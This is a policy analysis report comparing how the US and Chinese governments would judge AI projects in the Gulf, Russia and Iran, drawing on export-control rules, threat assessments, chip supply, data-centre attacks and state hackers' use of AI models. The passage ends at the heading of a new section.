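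China's trade restrictions reveal more about whom it considers a threat than its principles do. The Ministry of Commerce keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that it bars from trade or investment in China. The first entries, in February 2023, were the American arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense, over weapons sales to Taiwan, and most later entries have also been American. In December 2024, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the American military. It imposed the same ban on exports to the Japanese military in January 2026, after Japan's prime minister suggested that an attack on Taiwan could draw in Japanese forces.

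All the restrictions described here concern Taiwan, nearby countries or the United States. This pattern fits Walt's point about proximity and Kroenig's about the reach of armies. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that China punishes the United States and whoever helps it over Taiwan. The lists alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The two sets of names side by side

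The table leaves out the United States and China, since each is the other's chief concern. The Mythos column follows an incomplete list from the Financial Times, so a country marked "not named" was not necessarily refused. If no list or white paper singles out a country, the last column describes China's official relations with it.

| Country | US threat assessment and strategy | US chip rules, late 2026 | Mythos, June 2026 | China's position |
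|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Among four main state challenges; strategy seeks stability | Arms-embargo group | Not named | Strategic partner |
| Iran | Among the four; considered weakened | Arms-embargo group | Not named | Partner, but opposes an Iranian bomb |
| North Korea | Among the four | Arms-embargo group | Not named | Treaty ally; banned many dual-use exports in 2013 |
| Pakistan | Missile threat | Licence needed | Not named | Close partner |
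| Israel | Security a "core interest" | Its chip designers cannot become "authorized" | Not named | Critical of it over Gaza |
| United Arab Emirates | Gulf support for US AI valued | Licence, except preapproved buyers | Not named | Partner, fellow BRICS member |
| India | Not among the four | Favoured group | Named | Disputed border |
| Japan | Ally | Favoured group | Named | Banned dual-use exports to its military |
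| Taiwan | Strategy asks allies to help deter conflict there | Its designers can become "authorized" | Not named | Claims it as Chinese territory |
| Indonesia, Brazil | Not among the four | Licence, diversion risk | Not named | Fellow BRICS members |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Not among the four | Licence, diversion risk | Not named | Trade partners |

North Korea is the only country on which both governments have imposed broad technology bans. China published its long list of banned dual-use exports to North Korea in September 2013 to carry out UN sanctions. But the two governments agree less than these bans suggest, because China's 2025 arms control paper dropped the country's earlier support for removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula. Both governments oppose an Iranian nuclear bomb, but they disagree about most other issues involving Iran.

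Washington and Beijing plainly take opposite sides on Japan, Taiwan and Pakistan. One government arms or favours each of these countries, while the other restricts or fears it. Russia belongs in this group if the US intelligence agencies' view counts as Washington's, and less clearly if the president's does. The disagreement over India is milder. China has a border dispute with India that turned deadly in 2020, while the United States gives India easier access to chips than it gives Singapore.

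The countries that Washington lists and Beijing leaves out matter most for AI, since several are building large data centres. Brazil, Indonesia and the Emirates all belong to BRICS, the group for which Xi proposed an open-source AI community. American officials see them as places where chips may leak, while Beijing sees them as customers and partners and would probably see a proposal to act against them as an attack on its own influence.

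### Votes and opinion polls

Official lists cover few countries, so political scientists often use votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how far apart states stand. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published the standard method in 2017. It gives each country a position on a line for each year, called its ideal point, which the researchers infer from its votes. In simplified form, a country's tendency to support or oppose a resolution is

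z = βθ + ε

where θ is the country's ideal point, β is how sharply the resolution divides countries along the line, and ε is chance. Two cut-off values then turn z into a yes, an abstention or a no. The distance between two countries is the gap between their values of θ.

The method is meant to separate changes in countries' positions from changes in the Assembly's agenda, which a simple count of agreements can't do. If the Assembly votes more often about Israel one year, the United States will disagree with more countries even if no government has changed its mind. To tell the difference, the researchers use resolutions that the Assembly repeats almost word for word from year to year.

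On this measure, the United States is near one end of the scale, close to Israel, and China is well towards the other end. India and the Gulf monarchies vote more like China than like the United States. The measure would be a bad predictor of whose AI Washington fears, since Indian organisations got Mythos and the White House welcomes Gulf money. Many of the votes concern Palestinian rights, disarmament or colonialism, and a state can oppose Washington on these issues every year and still buy its weapons. Single votes can be even more misleading. In February 2025, the United States voted with Russia and North Korea against a resolution on Ukraine that its European allies supported, while China abstained.

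Surveys come closer to measuring fear, though the public's rather than the government's. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 3,600 American adults, about four in ten named China as the greatest threat to the United States and about a quarter named Russia. In recent surveys by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Chinese respondents viewed Russia most favourably and Japan, India and the United States among the least favourably.

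These surveys asked different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. A Chinese respondent can dislike India without thinking it dangerous. But the surveys show that it would be hard to persuade both publics to treat Russia as a common target, because it is the country Americans fear most after China and the one Chinese respondents like best. Neither survey asked about AI laboratories, and an American who names Russia may be thinking of nuclear missiles or Ukraine.

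### Lists that move with trade

A sanctions list can also change while the threat stays the same. In January 2026, two months before the intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI, the Commerce Department made it easier for China to buy some advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with a case-by-case review. By November the department was tightening the rules for Brazil. The Brazilian rule was itself aimed at China, so these decisions don't show that Washington had grown less worried about China or more worried about Brazil.

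Beijing also bargains with its restrictions. As part of a truce in November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025), and China suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. A restriction that a government will lift in exchange for tariff relief is poor evidence of what it considers intolerable. The threat assessment is better evidence in this respect, because intelligence agencies do not bargain over tariffs. The ban on arms-related exports to Japan would become better evidence if Beijing kept it through a trade deal with Tokyo.

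## How do the two governments see the Gulf's AI projects?

In January 2024, a congressman asked the US Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42, the main AI company of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In July 2026, the department let G42 buy the most advanced American chips without a licence. The UAE and Saudi Arabia keep ties with both the United States and China, and have enough money and electricity to matter in AI. Over those two and a half years, the US government weighed the value of their projects as allies' assets against the risk that American technology would reach China through them.

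### What the Gulf has built

The Emirati and American presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 was to lead a consortium with American partners and build up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building the first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and the rest of the campus is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

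The first 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate UAE should come online in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes them as almost finished, while The National described progress as unclear in late October. All the data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 MW. Stargate's first 200 MW would be a large addition to that, and the full gigawatt would use almost three times as much as all those data centres combined.

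Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Microsoft has a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up in 2025.

| Project | Owner or operator | Late 2026 | Plans |
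|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42, with American partners | First 200 MW under construction | 1 GW, on a campus of up to 5 GW |
| Humain's cloud | Humain | Running on Nvidia and AMD chips | Up to 84 MW of new Nvidia systems, about 27,000 chips |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | DataVolt will own and operate it; Humain is co-developer | 100 MW under construction | 360 MW in the first phase |

Humain targets 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, much more than it has now, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Foreign customers will use much of the capacity it has already promised. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, and an unnamed American client will get 50 MW of the new Nvidia systems.

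Neither government has published a count of the chips that have arrived. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. Humain expects to fit about 6,000 chips of the same generation into 14 MW, so 35,000 would need about 80 MW. G42's chips from that first approval would therefore fill less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

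Both countries also have their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, has released the open-weight Falcon models since 2023. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They built it by further training Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university has since built a successor on its own base model. Humain offers ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that began at the Saudi government's data and AI authority. None of these models has matched the strongest American or Chinese systems, and for now the Gulf matters to the two powers mainly because of its chips, money and electricity.

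### How American technology could reach China

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips could benefit from a Gulf data centre in three ways. Someone could ship the chips on to China. The company could rent the chips over the internet. Or engineers who work with both American and Chinese partners could pass on software, model weights or methods without going through customs.

In a 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that G42 did extensive business with Chinese military companies, state-owned companies and intelligence services. He asked her to consider G42 for the Entity List, the department's blacklist, and warned that technology from Microsoft, Dell and others was "at significant risk for diversion" to G42's affiliates in China (*Letter to Secretary Raimondo on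 AI Firm Ties to PRC Military*, 2024). The warning is about what G42 could do, which is weaker evidence than a case in which it passed American technology to those affiliates.

G42 got rid of its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. The chairmen of two House committees were not satisfied, and in July of that year, about three months after Microsoft announced its investment in G42, they asked for a classified briefing on the company. It is much harder to show that a company's staff have stopped talking to former partners than to check that it has sold shares and replaced hardware.

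The 2025 agreement between the US and the UAE extended the break with China from one company to the whole country. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. When the Commerce Department approved the first sales that November, it required both the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making the requirements public. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether they cover remote rental of the chips and the transfer of know-how as well as smuggling.

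### Nine months of trust

The July 2026 rule shows how far Washington now trusts the UAE. The Commerce Department took the country off its lists for chemical and biological weapons concerns and for missile concerns, and put it in the group that gets the most generous export exemptions. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and their subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or a separate approval, and the agencies' exemption doesn't cover Emirati state-owned companies or government contractors.

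The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Emirati army has no such deadline. US officials seem to have more doubts about G42 than about the Emirati state, even though the state's national security adviser controls G42.

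Nobody seems sure what becoming a US company would mean for G42. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), it could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares, or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. By September, G42 was in early talks about an American majority owner. The export-control experts EnterpriseAM consulted had never seen such a condition and couldn't explain how it fits the security reasoning behind the controls.

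American ownership would give Washington more power over G42, but it would not by itself stop an employee or a tenant from passing technology to China. It would also damage G42's business, because the company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing that stays under their own legal control. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

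The rule also rewards the UAE for things that have little to do with AI. The Commerce Department praises the UAE's help in the war against Iran and mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also promises to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to pay for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the security risks. The rule is therefore poor evidence that officials have stopped worrying about leaks. They may think the risk is worth taking for an ally and investor, or they may have had other reasons to overlook it.

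### American chips as a tie to Washington

Supporters of the Gulf deals think isolating these countries would be a greater mistake than working with them. The Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon", in which the United States keeps its lead by adding computing power abroad as well as at home. On this view, a gigawatt of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle help run is part of the American total. The deals also make the UAE depend on Washington, because chips age and each new generation needs another American approval. The Emirates therefore have a reason to keep Chinese partners out for as long as they want the best hardware.

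The best evidence for this is that the UAE accepted the break with China, and G42 was willing to discuss giving up majority control to keep its chips. The UAE's ties with the US have continued to grow. On 2 November 2026, G42, OpenAI and the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models in oil production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

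Some critics also think that Washington exaggerates the leakage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from 2025, claims there is no evidence that military-linked Chinese companies would run sensitive work on foreign cloud services, because no government would allow it. This is plausible for military secrets, but a civilian Chinese laboratory could still narrow the American lead by renting chips abroad to train an ordinary commercial model. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres covers that case, and the computing power it lets Chinese customers rent without a licence is a very small share of what Stargate UAE would hold.

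But the US also depends on the Gulf. The UAE is a large investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and G42's American shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, have influence in Washington and want the chips to keep coming. An administration that threatened to cut off G42 would face objections from all of them. The Gulf's dependence on the US also lasts only while Washington keeps supplying the technology. On 20 November, Trump announced that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he applied this to the Gulf, the projects would lose the American operators who make them look safe to him. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would then have more reason to buy from China, where Chinese chips were good enough.

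### What the drone strikes showed

Iran has already treated Gulf data centres as American targets. On 1 March 2026, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to put out fires did further damage in some places (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

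Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one can take over when another fails. This protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). In September, more than six months after the attacks, Amazon was still reporting disruption in the region.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed. Even so, an executive at an Emirati state AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate had never stopped. The strikes show that relatively cheap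 weapons can disable a data centre for months, but not that a few attacks would make a rich government abandon a project.

The UAE is changing its plans instead. It will probably spread the rest of the 5 GW over several sites, and officials are considering underground halls, drone interceptors, backup power and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. But large training runs work best when the chips are close together, and each site needs its own grid connection and cooling.

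These defences would also make joint enforcement harder. Hendrycks and colleagues count on rivals being able to sabotage or strike a data centre, and a single campus in a flat desert is very exposed. A network of buried sites with air defences would also withstand American or Chinese attacks better, and inspectors would have more places to visit. The UAE is adding these defences because of Iran.

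### What Beijing might see

The evidence for Beijing's view is more indirect. It consists of China's general technology policy, its companies' business in the region and the terms that the Gulf states accepted from Washington, so the judgments that follow are inferences. Chinese press coverage of G42's ownership talks offers little evidence of what officials think. *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), on the financial news site 东方财富网, reports the ownership options as a company story about chip supply.

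A Chinese official could reasonably see Stargate UAE as an American outpost. American companies supply its chips and help to run it, the UAE has promised to cut AI ties with China, and the site is near an air base that American forces use. If the campus strengthens OpenAI, it strengthens the competitor that worries China most. But on Kroenig's theory, Beijing would lose little freedom of action if the Emirates themselves became stronger, because China's armed forces have few means of invading the Gulf. Beijing's objection would therefore be to American power, and the remedy would be to limit American computing power wherever it is located.

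The Gulf is also a market for Chinese technology. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Emirati developers built K2 Think from a Chinese model even after G42 had removed its Huawei equipment. The American agreement covers AI ties, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so China can keep some influence in the Gulf without selling chips there. If China joined a campaign against Emirati AI, it would also undercut Xi's offer of an open-source AI community to the BRICS countries.

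When Washington warned companies around the world in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, China's Ministry of Commerce objected and warned that anyone who helped enforce the measure might be breaking Chinese law. A Gulf company that refused Huawei's chips to please Washington could, in principle, fall under that warning. But Beijing was complaining about American pressure, which implies that it wants to win back Gulf customers rather than see their projects closed.

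Beijing may not regard the Gulf projects as much of a threat. Their models lag behind the leading ones, most of the planned capacity doesn't exist yet, and Washington can withhold the next generation of chips.

### How each side would rank a Gulf project

On present evidence, Washington would probably consider the Emirati project much less dangerous than anything in Russia, Iran or North Korea, but more dangerous than a similar project in Japan or India. It worries about leakage in the UAE in a way that it doesn't in Japan, as the expiry date for G42 shows. It would probably rank Humain about the same. Saudi Arabia didn't get the July exemptions, and Humain still depends on American export approval, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), but that difference may be due as much to the UAE's help in the war as to the two companies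 themselves.

Beijing would probably rank the Gulf projects below those in Japan and Taiwan, where proximity to China and territorial disputes add to the danger. It has somewhat more reason than Washington to dislike the Gulf projects as they are now, because they add to American computing power and shut out Chinese suppliers. Neither government has much reason to put a Gulf project on a joint target list, because Washington would be attacking its own investment and Beijing would be attacking a trading partner.

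Switching to a Chinese partner would make a Gulf project more worrying to Washington and less worrying to Beijing. If G42's American approval lapsed in April 2027, for example, the company might turn to Huawei for chips and Alibaba for models. The buildings, the owner and perhaps many of the engineers would stay the same. But Washington would immediately see the project as the leak Gallagher warned of, in a country with American bases. Beijing would gain a large customer where there had been an American outpost, and it might start shielding the project with trade or its veto at the UN Security Council. The Gulf states know this and can use it to bargain with both governments.

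If the UAE or Saudi Arabia built a frontier model that neither power controlled, both governments would have more to fear. In the invented example, this raises c, the chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, and both governments multiply by the same c. Washington would probably still be more alarmed, since it has troops in the region and would have lost its hold over a client state. Beijing might tolerate the model, or even welcome it, unless it took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. But as long as the model ran on American chips, Washington could act without Beijing's agreement by refusing to supply new ones. It would need China's help only once Chinese suppliers could replace what it withheld, and by then those suppliers would be earning money from the project.

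## How do they see AI projects in Russia and Iran?

Unlike the Gulf states, Russia and Iran can't legally buy American chips, so their AI projects rely on Chinese hardware and on models that anyone can download. Washington is more consistently hostile to Iran than to Russia, and Beijing has more reason to protect Russia than Iran. The evidence therefore only partly supports the expectation that Washington would target both countries and Beijing would protect both.

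### Russia's models and the chips they need

Sber, Russia's largest bank, builds GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex builds its own models. In July 2026 Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which it also offers to developers as open source, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026).

Sber's chief executive, German Gref, says Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones, which are about six months behind American ones, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). He blames a shortage of computing power. In remarks quoted in Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*, he said success now goes to whoever can run many experiments in parallel, and he fears the gap will last. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development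 at Yandex, agreed that building AI in Russia is very hard under present conditions, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026).

If Gref is right, Russia is a year behind the United States, closer than the "couple of years" Scher and colleagues give the nearest developer outside the two leading countries. If Trump is right about the American lead over China, Russia is a year and a half to two years behind. Gref referred to "all estimates" without naming one, and he has a product to sell and a reason to ask for more chips. His six-month figure is therefore probably the optimistic end of the range.

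Sber runs GigaChat on stockpiled Western chips, some Chinese ones and some uncompetitive Russian ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. In May 2026, while Putin was visiting Beijing, Gref said he hoped to use Chinese processors. The most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950, but Huawei's Chinese customers are ahead of Sber in the queue. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth. This year Huawei wants to make 750,000 of the version for running models, but SMIC, which manufactures the chips, gets low yields. Tom's Hardware did not expect the version for training to ship before the last quarter of 2026.

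Russian factories can't fill the gap. In January Sber bought 41.9% of Element, which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, but Element's chips go into weapons and industrial equipment. Russia's most advanced chipmaking programme aims to produce 65-nanometre chips by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading manufacturers. Sanctions can also leave owners of existing hardware without the maker's support, so one breakdown may mean replacing a whole machine.

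The queue for Huawei's chips suggests that Chinese companies do face limits on computing power, although Gref claims they face practically none. Beijing could help Sber only by taking chips away from Chinese companies, so its friendship with Moscow will probably bring Russia more diplomatic support than hardware.

### Chinese models on Russian servers

Chinese software reaches Russia much more easily. For *Восточный ветер в облаках* (2026), Kommersant asked Russian cloud companies which models their business customers use. On Yandex's platform, customers used 597 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the first half of 2026, eighteen times as many as a year earlier. Yandex's own models accounted for 54%, Alibaba's Qwen for 21.2%, DeepSeek for 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight models for 7.5%. At another provider, MWS Cloud, customers used about 400 billion tokens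 of Chinese models, eleven times the total for all of 2025.

The Yandex figure may overstate Russia's independence. In 2025 Yandex said it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its main models, from the weights of a Qwen model. The Russian market is also small. MWS Cloud expects Russian spending on language models to reach 19.6 billion roubles, or about $230 million, in 2026.

The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) contrasts the growing Russian demand for Chinese models with Moscow's aim of a homegrown "sovereign AI" industry. Most companies reconcile the two by running Chinese models on Russian servers. Alexander Tugov of the hosting company Selectel told Kommersant that using a Chinese developer's own service would send a company's data abroad.

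This arrangement leaves Beijing with little control. It could stop Huawei from selling chips to Sber, or stop Alibaba from publishing its next model, but it can't withdraw a copy of Qwen that already runs in Moscow, just as Washington can't withdraw OpenAI's open-weight models.

### Iran's smaller effort

Iran has produced much less. In March 2025 Hossein Afshin, its vice president for science, unveiled the prototype of a national AI platform, which Sharif University of Technology helped develop. He said it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. The finished version was due about a year later, by which time Iran was at war with the United States and Israel.

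Iranian developers have also adapted foreign open-weight models to Persian. Part AI built its Dorna model on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind on an earlier Llama model. In Russia, Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has about 700 billion parameters, in late 2025.

More money alone wouldn't close that gap. The American embargo covers advanced chips, so Iranian buyers have to go through intermediaries. In 2024 and 2025, electricity shortages led the government to repeatedly close offices and factories. No Iranian laboratory is known to have trained a model close to the frontier, and doing so would be harder for Iran's developers than it is for Sber.

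### What Russia and Iran have done with AI

Russia and Iran have both used AI against other states, mostly with technology made by others. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that searches for targets on its own. The drone carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an American Nvidia module. Iran's best-known drone, the Shahed, can fly to fixed coordinates without AI. Commanders of Iran's Revolutionary Guards have claimed to use AI in missile guidance, but outsiders can't easily check this.

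Some of the best public evidence about hacking comes from American AI companies, which can see what their users ask for. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hacking groups linked to several governments had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Forest Blizzard, or APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, researched satellite communications and radar imaging and asked for help with scripts. Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian group, asked for text, probably for fraudulent emails, and for ways to hide malicious software. OpenAI judged that its models added little to what hackers could already do with other tools.

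That October, OpenAI described another Iranian group, CyberAv3ngers, which had asked ChatGPT about the devices that control industrial machinery. The group had broken into such devices at American water utilities in 2023. In January 2025 Google found that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among state-backed hackers, while Russian groups hardly used it. Google suggested that the Russians might be running models themselves and avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring.

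A later case fits that suggestion. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malicious software that it attributed, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The software sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese model, through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. Qwen wrote the commands that collected information and documents from the victim's computer. An agreement between the United States and China to shut down every AI laboratory in Russia would not have prevented the attack.

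American prosecutors and sanctions officials have made similar accusations. In July 2024 the Justice Department seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts. It said they were part of an AI-assisted propaganda operation organised by an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service. That December the Treasury sanctioned a Moscow institute for spreading AI-generated disinformation during the American election on behalf of Russian military intelligence. The institute had put its AI tools on its own server so that foreign hosting companies couldn't cut it off. The same day the Treasury also sanctioned a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for trying to influence the election.

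These cases are good evidence of hostile intent but weak evidence of capability. Most involve ordinary office tasks, such as drafting emails and writing scripts. The cases also predate models as good at hacking as Mythos, so OpenAI's 2024 reassurance may no longer hold. If it doesn't, the danger from a Russian or Iranian hacking group will depend mostly on which models the group can get.

### How Washington would rank the two countries

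The intelligence agencies and the chip embargo treat Russia and Iran alike, but President Trump doesn't. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he called Putin "my friend" in Shenzhen on 19 November and has rejected new sanctions on Russia. On the same trip, he promised not to let Iran get a nuclear weapon.

Kroenig's theory also distinguishes between Russia and Iran. Russia's nuclear arsenal already deters an American invasion, so a strong Russian AI system would only slightly reduce the United States' freedom to use force. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the United States has bombed it. An AI system that let Iran deter American attacks would therefore limit what the United States could do in the Gulf, as an Iranian nuclear weapon would.

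But Russia is much more likely to build such a system. In the invented example, Iran would have a high M (the harm from misuse or leakage) and a very low c (the chance of reaching a dangerous level), while Russia would have a higher c. An official who weighed both might reasonably rank Russia as the greater danger, even under a president who likes Putin. American officials who wanted to list Russia would also have to say what they would do about it, because sabotage or a strike against a nuclear power could start a war that neither Washington nor Beijing wants.

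### What Beijing has offered them

China officially supports Russian AI, but most of that support has not yet been put into practice. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sber to develop AI cooperation with China. In May 2026 he and Xi signed a declaration that called for closer cooperation on AI and supported China's proposal for a global AI governance body. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с президентом РФ В. Путиным в городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) describes their meeting on 18 November, where Putin said he wanted to do more with China in areas including trade, energy and education.

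AI played a small part when Xi, Putin and Trump met the next day. Putin said that Russia was ready to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The four points in the joint declaration cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but not AI, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three countries also promised to hold a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

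That promise would make Russia one of the countries deciding whom to stop under any future target list. Xi told the other two leaders that major countries have "special responsibilities" and should not challenge one another's red lines. If he wanted a similar arrangement for AI, he would probably want Russia to help enforce it, and Putin's offer suggests Russia would accept. Washington would then have to drop Russia from its list of dangerous projects or do without the arrangement. But when Xi called for keeping AI under human control, he spoke only of China and the United States, according to Sada El-Balad's *الرئيس الصيني لـ ترامب*.

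Iran has received less from China than Russia has. China and Iran signed a 25-year cooperation agreement in 2021 but never officially published its text. Some technology has reached Iran through companies. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Tiandy, a Chinese maker of AI surveillance cameras, partly for helping the Revolutionary Guards get American components. Iran and Russia are both members of BRICS, so they could join the open-source AI community that Xi proposed at the group's 2026 summit. The Daily Jagran reports that he also proposed a shared cloud platform. If that platform rented out computing power, Iranian developers could use Chinese chips without importing any.

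### Why Beijing might object anyway

China shares a border of about 4,200 kilometres with Russia and fought the Soviet Union along it in 1969. Under Walt's theory, a capable neighbour with nuclear weapons is threatening even when relations are good. In June 2025 The New York Times published details of an internal FSB document that called China "the enemy" and accused Chinese agents of trying to recruit Russians and obtain military technology. If the FSB is right, China wants to know what Russian weapons can do and doesn't rely on Russia to tell it. Russia also sells weapons to India, and China would not want Russian AI to help the Indian army on the Himalayan border.

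Some Chinese scholars doubt Russia's intentions. Feng Yujun, a Russia specialist at Peking University, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that Russia was trying to overturn the existing order by war, whereas China wanted to settle disputes peacefully. He was writing about Ukraine and didn't mention AI in his argument. But Kroenig wants to keep new technology away from states with that kind of ambition, and Feng's description of Russia would give a Chinese official a reason to keep it away from Russia.

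Loss of control over AI would worry Beijing more in Russia than in Iran, because Russia has nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge to keep such weapons under human control doesn't bind Russia, and the Shenzhen declaration didn't extend it to Russia. If a faulty Russian AI system gave a false warning of an attack, China would be in danger too.

China relies on Russia as a partner against American pressure and as a supplier of energy that no foreign navy can blockade. Beijing would probably accept some risk from Russian AI to keep that. Letting Sber wait for its chips would also be an easier precaution than joint enforcement, and China could slow Russian AI without admitting that it meant to.

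China's main worry about Iran is oil. Before the war China bought most of Iran's oil exports, but it bought more in total from Iran's Arab neighbours, and much of that passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (2026) reported Trump's claim that he and Xi agreed Iran should fully reopen the strait, but found no sign that Xi or Putin had promised to help end the war. If AI made Iran better at attacking tankers, ports or desalination plants, China would suffer along with the United States. By Kroenig's argument, however, China could benefit, because an Iran that could keep American forces out of the Gulf would weaken China's chief rival. Beijing's view would therefore depend on whether it expected Iran to use AI to deter attacks or to threaten shipping.

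### A dispute about supply

For now, neither Russia nor Iran seems close to building an AI system that the United States or China would fear in itself. If the United States asked China for help, it would therefore probably ask China to limit what it supplies. It might ask China to deny both countries chips, close Chinese cloud services to their armed forces, or stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models.

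China would lose little by refusing Iran Ascend chips while Huawei can't fill its Chinese orders, and doing so would protect the shipping China depends on. Refusing Sber the chips would mean going back on a declaration Xi signed in May. Stopping Alibaba or DeepSeek from publishing weights would be hardest, because it would deprive every other country that uses their models and end the open-source policy Xi has been offering to BRICS. OpenAI publishes weights too, so Beijing could fairly ask Washington to impose the same rule on American companies.

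## How do they see AI projects in Israel, India and US-allied countries?

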